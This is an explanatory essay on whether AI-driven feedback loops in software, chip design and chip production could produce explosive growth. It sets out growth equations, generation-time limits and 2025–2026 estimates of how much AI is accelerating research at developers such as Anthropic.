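For example, suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and a project can now afford to run just one human-level system. If the project needs another twenty years to work out how to build one, the same budget will run 1,024. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue consistently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

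He based the post on a talk with Carl Shulman. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes more optimistic earlier writers, who expected human-level software to follow within two decades of cheap human-level hardware. Sandberg doubted that link, pointing out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

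A late takeoff in Sandberg's sense is sharp because it starts with a large jump. Once the new system is using all the available computers, it has to wait for more, just as a system in an early takeoff does. The jump might still change the form of growth by taking AI past Bostrom's crossover.

### How much hardware is waiting now?

One rough version of the overhang argument starts with an AI that runs on $100 million of hardware. A government might gather $100 billion of hardware, a thousandfold increase, and tuning the software might bring another thousandfold gain in efficiency. Only the first increase comes from spare hardware, and it depends on the AI starting a thousand times below the limit. In 2026 the leading developers already run the largest clusters, so a new system at one of them would start much closer to the limit.

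By Sandberg's reasoning, that should leave little room for a jump, but he expected the first human-level AI to need nearly all its makers' hardware just to run. Training a language model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a cluster that has trained a model can run many copies of it. Even an early takeoff could therefore begin with the workforce of millions that Chan and colleagues estimate for one developer.

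But developers already use those chips for training, experiments and paying customers. Moving them to automated research would displace that work, and a developer can move only as many as it has. If 25% of its compute already goes into automated research, moving all the rest would multiply the compute for research by four. With λ = 0.6, research would go 2.3 times as fast. If the share is only 5%, the move would multiply the compute by 20 and the speed by six. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of research spending between experiments and running AI researchers among the figures they most want companies to publish.

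Acquiring chips from outside the company offers another limited gain. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. If production has doubled for several years, the total stock has also been doubling about every year. A company that owned a tenth of all AI chips would have ten times as many if it acquired the rest, but it would reach the same number in a little over three years by keeping its share of the growing stock.

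Some hardware does stand idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was no longer a shortage of chips, and that the company had chips it could not plug in because it didn't have enough data-centre space with power. The same shortage of powered space would hinder an AI trying to use idle chips.

### From a single purchase to a loop

Yudkowsky uses bond interest to explain the difference between one addition and a continuing loop in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A friend who earns $100,000 a year buys one $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. His cumulative earnings still grow linearly, by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000. If he had $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his savings would grow exponentially, by 4% a year.

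Yudkowsky's test for a real feedback loop is to imagine a friend unexpectedly finding $10,000. The money makes a lasting difference to his earning power if he invests half of whatever he finds, but not if he buys $100 of bonds every year regardless. For AI, the equivalent test is whether an unexpected gain in software leads to more compute later.

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. The software loop, the one in the growth models, uses existing chips, so its delay is mostly the time needed for experiments and training.

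In the chip technology loop, AI helps design better chips or better ways of making them. Engineers have to check a new design, and a factory has to make test chips and correct the faults before mass production. Processing a batch of advanced chips takes about three months, and then someone has to install them in a data centre. A new design can often use an existing factory, but a new manufacturing process may need different machines.

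The chip production loop is the slowest. AI and robots would help build more chip factories, the equipment inside them, and the power stations and data centres that the chips need. A new factory for advanced chips usually takes two to four years to build and equip. Robots might shorten that, but building the robots would also take time.

### Compute inside the equation

Suppose compute rises with software efficiency as C ∝ A^η, so that a 1% gain in software eventually brings an η% increase in compute. In the research equation, C was only part of the coefficient. Now it contributes to the growth exponent:

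n = 1 + λ(1 + η) − β

The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, with A and C both starting at 1. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured η.

| η | n | First doubling of A | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | A at t = 5 | C at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.15 times as long | 32 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.04 times as long | 87 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.93 times as long | 1,024 | 32 |

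This changes the form of growth. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes longer than the last, but with η = 0.5 each takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at t = 10. A one-time addition of chips would not change n.

Growth becomes explosive when η is above β/λ − 1, which is one third in this example. The harder it is to find new ideas, the more the hardware has to contribute. If β is 1.5, η has to be above 1.5. If β is 0.65, the software loop is almost explosive by itself, and an η of just over 0.08 is enough.

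*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds something similar in a richer model, where research in each sector also helps research in others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to singular growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. A small contribution from hardware research can therefore matter a great deal, but the six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated.

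Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, and then add up the strengths. In the last row of the table, the exponent of 1.1 is the sum of 0.2 from past discoveries (1 − β), 0.6 from more AI labour, and 0.3 from more compute (λη).

η is itself a product. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises an AI company's revenue by 0.8%, the company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips, and 1% more spending buys 0.6% more chips because suppliers raise their prices. Then η is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and n is 1.09, so doubling times shorten. If suppliers are already working at full capacity and 1% more spending buys only 0.3% more chips, η falls to 0.24 and n to 0.94. This change alone is enough to make doubling times lengthen instead.

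Past growth rates can give a misleading value for η. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, and chip production is doubling. These rates give an η of log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, well above the one third needed in the example. But η should count only the chips that would not exist without the better software, and investors might have paid for most of the new chips anyway.

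### Would faster chips speed up chip design?

Chan and colleagues give chips as an example of a feedback loop that existed long before modern AI, because better chips run better tools for designing chips. In 2008 one of Yudkowsky's readers argued that this already made Moore's Law recursive. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Yudkowsky used 18 months.)

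Yudkowsky answered in *Sustained Strong Recursion* with a thought experiment about Intel's engineers. Suppose they could use only computers from 1998, ten years out of date. Or suppose they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, gaining the speed but none of the knowledge. He guessed that a doubling would take 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second. Computers were not the bottleneck, since Intel probably spent far more on salaries and factories.

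His guess implies a very weak loop. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about 100 times as fast. If that speedup cuts the doubling time only from 18 months to 17, each doubling of computer speed makes chip research less than 1% faster.

Yudkowsky didn't work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him. A commenter objected that engineers could not design or simulate a chip with billions of transistors using computers from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that they would link many old computers, at a cost that would be trivial for Intel. He conceded that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be harder. Another reader thought the real difficulty was getting smaller circuits to work reliably.

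The two sides may both be right, because an input can be essential even when more of it is of little use. Suppose the production function from the discussion of experiment compute has s = 0.5, with a weight of 5% on computers and 95% on everything else. Making computers 100 times as fast then cuts the doubling time from 18 months to 17.1, very close to Yudkowsky's guess, while making them 100 times slower raises it to about nine years, unless the company buys more of them.

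AI changes this calculation if it takes over the engineers' work as well as speeding up their tools. Yudkowsky illustrated the extreme case with researchers who are software running on the chips they design. If they received chips from six doublings in the future, they would think 64 times as fast and make 64 times as much progress per calendar year. He stressed that this was unrealistic. It assumes that their robots and instruments speed up along with their thoughts, and Hanson complained that it left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

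Factories are the most important omission. Suppose computers have a weight of 5%, engineers 45%, and factory work and physical tests 50%. Making the first two 100 times as productive would not quite double the speed of chip research. To speed it up much more, AI engineers would also have to make the physical work faster or learn to do without some of it.

### What AI has added so far

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini language models, had simplified a circuit in one of Google's planned AI chips. The agent also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Here AI added to its own developer's compute without needing a new factory. But the gain resembles the single bond. With λ = 0.6, 0.7% more compute makes research about 0.4% faster, and the rule can't recover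 the same machines twice.

Earning money to buy more chips is the broader route to more compute. 80,000 Hours considers a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker. It could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and the world might then spend trillions of dollars on making more. The first owners would want to expand, but the gap between cost and revenue would probably shrink as buyers bid up the price of chips and more AI workers competed for the same jobs. Chip makers would then receive more of the money and could put it into new factories.

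Extra money doesn't always speed up a technology by much. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of how renewable technologies improved. The measures hardly responded, and some followed almost straight lines. This is only one case, and it is better evidence about the chip technology loop than about chip production, because funding research differs from ordering a product that already works.

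### The limits of physical supply

Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may limit future growth in compute. Shortages had begun before their paper appeared. Microsoft lacked powered space, and SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI processors need, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

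An AI data centre needs processors, memory and electricity together, so the scarcest of them limits how much computing it can do. If a company doubles its processors but can increase its power supply by only 20%, it can run only 20% more of them. Better chip technology can ease this shortage. If all the processors also do 40% more work per unit of electricity, the company can do 68% more computing with the same 20% increase in power. But better processors don't relieve a memory shortage or speed up the construction of a factory.

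These limits become tighter as the loop speeds up. Suppose one unit of time in the table is a year. With η = 0.5, compute at first has to double every 17 months, which is slower than chip production grows today. Before the end of the third year, it has to double in less than a year. After five years it has to double every eight months, and after nine years every seven weeks, which is less time than it now takes to process one batch of chips. If manufacturers can't keep up, η falls, and once it drops below one third, software doubling times start to lengthen again.

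## Can more resources keep shortening the cycle?

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) calculated when a feedback loop between AI research and cheaper computers would reach infinity. At most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were halving the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial researchers matched this human community, the cost would halve in two years, and faster still as their numbers grew.

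*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the philosopher Toby Ord published in August 2026, retells the idea with simpler numbers. Suppose chips double in speed after two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those chips. The next doubling also takes two years of their work, but they now work twice as fast, so only one calendar year passes. The one after that takes half a year, and so on:

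2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After four years, the chips would be infinitely fast. Yudkowsky made the same argument on a mailing list in 1996. Hanson (1996) replied that computing power isn't the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doublings.

In Solomonoff's equations, the time until the number of artificial researchers becomes infinite depends on how much money people spend on them. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, it takes about 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes 21.5 years. Spending a hundred times as much therefore shortens the wait by a factor of less than five, and growth is singular in both cases. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally and expected growth of at least a hundredfold.

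The series adds up to four years only if every step in making a faster chip speeds up along with the researchers. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years, but then the chips double in speed every three months for as long as progress lasts. After ten years they are about 500 million times as fast as at the start, but growth has become exponential, so their speed never reaches infinity.

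### Why smooth equations hide the delay

Generation time is the time an improvement takes to contribute to the next improvement. It does not appear in dA/dt = b·A^n, where any gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In a real laboratory, researchers may have to train an improvement into a new model, test the model and start using it before the improvement helps them find another.

Ord compares the loop to a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the noise rises in steps. These steps are short enough for a smooth equation to describe the noise well, but the steps in AI development may last months or years.

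The next table shows how much this can matter. It compares dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1, to two versions in which gains arrive only at the end of each cycle. Each cycle adds A² times the cycle's length.

| Time | Smooth equation | Cycles of 0.1 | Cycles of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | no value | 16,250 | 2 |
| 2 | no value | a number with 104 digits | 6 |

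Cutting the cycle to a tenth of its length makes an enormous difference by t = 2, but the value stays finite. The smooth equation reaches an infinite value because its gains compound infinitely often in a finite time. The frequency of compounding matters much more when growth is super-exponential than it does for a bank account, which grows only slightly faster when interest compounds daily instead of yearly.

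### Infinitely many cycles in a finite time

Ord proves that a process that advances in cycles has singular growth if it meets two conditions, and only then:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time.
2. The gains add up without limit.

Generation times have to fall fast enough, not just approach zero, as the following totals show, where m is the cycle number.

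| Cycles completed | Cycle m takes 1/m | Cycle m takes 1/m² | Cycle m takes 1/2^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.550 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.644 | 1.000 |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 1.645 | 1.000 |
| Infinitely many | never | 1.645 | 1 |

According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec found the same dividing line. If successive generations of machines run at speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., and their total grows without limit. If the speeds are 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., the total is finite, even though the speeds don't double each time as they do in Solomonoff's example.

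Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each cycle multiplies A by 2^A and cycle m takes 1/m. If A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four cycles, but growth isn't singular. In another example, cycle m adds only 1/m to A and takes 1/m^1.01. The cycles shorten just fast enough for growth to be singular, but after a million of them A has risen by only about 14.

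Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be.

A minimum generation time always rules out singular growth, because only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date. Growth can still be super-exponential. With cycles of length 1, the example in the first table goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, so each generation improves on the last by a larger factor. Ord considers super-exponential growth without a singularity the normal result when a loop's gains accelerate.

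This also means that doubling times can fall without the cycle getting shorter. Suppose a cycle always takes a year, and capability doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and rises 16-fold in the third. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three. But it can keep falling only if each generation multiplies capability by more than the previous one did. If there is a limit to how much one generation can improve on another, a fixed cycle also limits the percentage growth rate.

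### More research with the same delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows what happens when a developer adds resources without shortening the delay. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number, R, is above 1 when a laboratory's small lead over its expected path grows from cycle to cycle. The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement begins to help research. As research throughput rises, the lead's growth rate approaches

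ln(R)/τ

At very high throughput, the laboratory quickly uses up whatever its current AI makes possible and then has to wait for the next system. The lead therefore multiplies by R at most once per delay. If R is 1.5 and τ is half a year, the lead's growth rate is limited to 0.81 a year, which doubles the lead about every ten months.

The next table is calculated from Burtsev's equation using these values. Throughput here is the laboratory's speed of advance multiplied by the rate at which its problems get harder.

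| Throughput (per year) | Doubling time of the lead with no delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 | 17 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 1.7 months | 12.2 months |
| 100 | 5 days | 10.5 months |
| Unlimited | zero | 10.3 months |

Extra compute helps a great deal while research is slow compared with the delay, but it helps less once research is fast. Raising throughput from 10 to 100 saves less than two months, whereas halving the delay would halve the minimum doubling time to about five months. This minimum applies to the growth of a small lead, not to capability as a whole. Burtsev assumed the half-year delay rather than measuring it, and he adds that limits on parallel research may take effect before the delay does.

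### Which steps would more chips shorten?

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of examples and adjust the model, and normally the next step has to wait for that adjustment. A developer with more chips can process larger batches and so needs fewer steps. But *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) explains that beyond a "critical batch size", enlarging the batch brings diminishing returns and raises the cost.

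More chips can also share the work within a step. But the model's layers still have to run in order, as *Power Lines* (2025) points out, and the chips spend time passing results to one another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) projects that for a model with 70 billion parameters, eight times as many chips would make each step 3.75 times as fast. The run would use about 2.1 times as many chip-hours, and dividing the model's work further would not make it any faster.

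We can't yet tell from these limits how short a frontier training run could become. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) found that the unavoidable delays inside and between chips were far too small to matter for the runs of that time. But larger models need more training data, and the critical batch size may not grow in proportion, so training may need more steps. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) estimated a minimum of about two weeks for a trillion-parameter model on the hardware of the time, and found that this minimum grows faster than the model's size. Better chips and training methods can lower the minimum, but continuing to enlarge models may offset those gains.

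Other parts of the cycle respond less to extra chips. A developer can run many evaluations side by side, but testing whether a model can work reliably for a month takes a month unless the model itself runs faster. An experiment that requires a long training run has the same limits as training. In the chip-production loop, more compute does little to speed up building a factory.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's cycle consists of six months of research, three of training and three of evaluation and release. In the next table, each generation is 50% more capable than the last. Research speeds up with λ = 0.6, training can become at most 3.75 times as fast, and evaluation and release always take three months.

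| Compute | Research | Training | Whole cycle | Capability multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 3 months | 12 months | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 0.8 months | 5.3 months | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 months | 0.8 months | 4.2 months | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | none | 0.8 months | 3.8 months | 3.6 |

The first tenfold increase in compute more than halves the cycle. Any further increase can save at most another month and a half. While the developer is expanding, doubling times fall and growth looks super-exponential. Once evaluation takes up most of the cycle, growth becomes almost exponential. If the extra compute also made each generation a bigger improvement, growth could keep accelerating even without much shorter cycles.

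### Using better software to shorten training

Better software can shorten training by reducing the amount of calculation a run needs, which more chips cannot do. Eth and Davidson give the example of software that makes training 30 times as efficient. A developer could use all of that gain to train a more powerful model, or could finish the run in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model.

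If each training run is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many runs take a finite time. Eth and Davidson start with a run of two months. If each run takes 90% as long as the one before, the total is 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, the total is eight months. They conclude that training would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

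Their series meets Ord's first condition only because it sets no minimum length for a run. Suppose a run can't take less than a week. If each run is 10% shorter than the last, the developer would complete 21 runs in about 18 months before reaching that minimum, and could then complete one a week. The minimum rules out infinitely many runs in a finite time, but a great deal could already have happened before it takes effect.

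A more serious problem is that the software gains a developer uses to shorten training don't make the next AI more capable. The returns to research therefore have to be high enough for both, and Eth and Davidson accept that they may not be. They also mention ways to improve AI without a long training run, such as better scaffolds and short periods of further training, but nobody knows how much these could help.

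Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, estimates how much this trade slows the acceleration. He thinks that without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Halving the training time uses up one more doubling, so progress takes about 20% longer to accelerate, and the growth exponent n falls from 1.2 to about 1.17. In a much more explosive case, the required doublings rise from one to two, and n falls from 2 to 1.5. As long as training can keep getting shorter, this trade can slow the acceleration but never bring n down to 1.

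That calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson's second model instead starts with AI suddenly taking over all the research while training is still slow. Half the compute then goes into continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months this model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
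|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A 100-day first training run makes the explosion take about three times as long, and a 30-day run about twice as long. Davidson therefore thinks that if training still takes about three months when an explosion begins, the explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months. Extra chips could shorten training. If using eight times as many chips made a 100-day run 3.75 times as fast, the run would take 27 days, but that speedup comes from a projection for a far smaller model than the one Davidson has in mind.

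In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden ran their simulations with and without the rule that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. The rule made almost no difference. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year was 57% with the rule and 56% without it, and the chance of more than ten years was 19% with it and 17% without it. Differences this small may be due to chance. The rule also lets training take longer again when progress slows, which makes the slowdown gentler.

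These results support the view that training alone won't stop software progress from accelerating. They are weaker evidence about the whole cycle, because the simulations set no minimum length for a training run, and Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, make sure they are safe or assess legal risks. Such pauses might well set the minimum generation time, and extra compute would do little to shorten them.

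### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. The loops he considers range from seconds, for redesigning a scaffold (which he doesn't expect to go far on its own), to decades, for inventing a successor to the light-based process that now prints the most advanced chips. If each cycle improves capability by about the same proportion, he expects four phases:

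1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and the cycle gets shorter. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The cycle reaches its minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

The second phase can greatly increase the growth rate. If each cycle raises capability by 50%, shortening it from a year to a month increases growth from 50% a year to about 130-fold a year. More compute could start this phase sooner and shorten the cycle further, but only by speeding up the steps that still determine the cycle's length. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount of capability, capability would grow linearly in the third phase.

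Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning. He warns that even without these phases, a plain tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. A company three months behind the leader would then trail by as much progress as two and a half years of research produced at the old pace.

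## Do measurements up to late 2026 show a self-sustaining loop?

By late 2026, Anthropic was using its own models in most of its research, and those models were improving about twice as fast as before. But this doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining, since a growing supply of chips can produce fast progress even in a damped loop.

Unremarkable progress doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev derives how fast a laboratory's small lead grows or shrinks when the recursive reproduction number, R, is close to 1. If improvements take half a year to feed back into research and throughput is 1 a year, the lead halves in about 20 years when R is 0.95 (a damped loop) and doubles in about 21 years when R is 1.05 (a self-sustaining loop). In both cases the lead changes by only about 3% in a year, so nobody could tell the two loops apart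 from a year of benchmark scores.

To distinguish them, researchers would have to measure how much research output rises when the AI gets better while staff and compute stay the same, then compare this gain with how much harder the next improvement has become. Existing tests measure what AI systems can do on research tasks, but Burtsev points out that they don't measure how a better system changes the productivity of later AI development. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on that effect, so most estimates of it are indirect.

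### What past research suggests about r

One indirect approach is to estimate r, the returns to software research, from historical data. If software efficiency has doubled each time cumulative research effort doubled, r is 1. In 2025, Eth and Davidson relied on such estimates to judge that feedback from automated researchers was probably strong enough for an explosion.

Later that year, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, made new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, as earlier work had done, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimate of r was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large and the range of estimates included values below 1 as well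 as above it.

Counting papers misses ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models use "residual connections", for example, which owe a great deal to work in computer vision. Epoch's researchers therefore tried a second method, based on the resources of one company. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field grew about threefold. As continuous annual rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Compute accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending, so it gets two thirds of the weight:

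r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This method leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. The measure of output is also weak, because Epoch's researchers had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was constant.

Their main objection concerns what r means when compute stops growing. Over the period behind the estimate, staff and compute grew together, so the data can't show what extra labour would have achieved alone. A software intelligence explosion would add AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips. If labour has a weight of only one third, doubling it raises research effort by 26%, not 100%. The effective return is then a third of r, which is about 0.32 for the company estimate and below 1 for all of Epoch's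 central estimates.

In the terms used earlier for compute bottlenecks, this is the case where the elasticity of substitution, s, is exactly 1 and labour's share stays at a third, so growth accelerates only if r exceeds 3. Whitfill and Wu could not determine whether s is above or below 1. Davidson would also answer that better software makes each experiment cheaper, which would undo much of the reduction. Historical data alone can't settle the question.

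Epoch's researchers therefore proposed experiments. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Another would randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and compare how much each group discovers. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They acknowledged that this needs enough compute for a frontier run, which few organisations have. One reader doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing research tasks, such as its need for very large amounts of data.

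Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could give random amounts of labour and compute to AI agents instead of human teams. It could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be guesses, but they would separate the two inputs that the historical record combines.

### How far below the threshold?

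In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Software efficiency has grown about threefold a year, and so has research effort, which makes r about 1.
2. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 ECI points. They assume that a doubling of software efficiency adds the same.
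3. For the loop to sustain itself with r at 1, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research effort. That requires about 15% more research effort for each point.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and corresponds to a recursive reproduction number of about 0.56.

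Both main inputs are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the annual growth of software efficiency, and the last two cover more of the training process. For productivity, they also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows R recalculated with these alternatives, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

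| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 3.5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

The loop exceeds the threshold only when both inputs take their highest values. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The table may also overstate the loop's strength by treating a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although labour is only one input to research. Research effort may have grown faster recently, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

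However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

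### How much more productive are the researchers?

The productivity gain is the least well-supported number in the calculation, because most of the evidence for it comes from staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on such a survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

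According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that if the new code is as good as the old, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about code quality.

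Spending on AI is rising quickly too. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. But spending is an input to research, and if each extra dollar buys less than the last, spending can rise steeply while output hardly changes.

A better test would give AI agents a fixed budget and a research problem with a clear result. METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR estimated people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. METR then had six AI models try to improve a highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement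 of about 4%. The models made only small contributions, although METR stressed that its estimate of what human work costs was very uncertain.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation for results like this in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The first gains require little spending, but further spending then achieves little until a better robot arrives. If research agents behave like this, a developer can't infer the loop's strength from the agents' early successes.

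AI may be improving faster at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by people and Claude. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Good decisions could matter more than fast coding where experiments are expensive, but the comparison doesn't show how much sooner the next model arrived as a result.

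### A more sceptical estimate

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts R between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the values in the table for a 1.4-fold productivity gain. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly and to far surpass people in fields such as formal mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers.

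He supports his view with OpenAI's records of how its models performed on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was much the same in July as over the first seven months of the year. By contrast, METR had estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolated from ECI scores that the equivalent length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would be about four hours, 16 times the length in OpenAI's records.

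Naam concedes that this "isn't an apples-to-apples comparison". METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check, while OpenAI's come from daily work. Researchers also tend to hand over harder and vaguer problems as their models improve, so the success rate can stay flat while the models do more useful work.

A more basic problem is that success without human help measures autonomy, and a loop can be strong without autonomy. Suppose an AI does a week's work each day but always needs a person to correct it once a day. It would fail an autonomy test on any task longer than a day, yet research would go several times as fast. Naam's evidence shows that full automation was not close in mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about how strongly AI-assisted research feeds back into itself.

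The same distinction matters for figures that Anthropic published in September, which Naam also cites. Anthropic reported that its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of its research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. These figures describe how the company divides its work. Claude could take part in nearly every task while speeding up research only a little, for instance if experiments still took most of the time.

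### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence that AI has sped up AI research. Anthropic started the process and invited METR to take part. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies let it access and use their models for free. The assessment is not wholly independent of the September estimate, because Cunningham works at METR.

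A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from August to October. It examined test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

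Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4.

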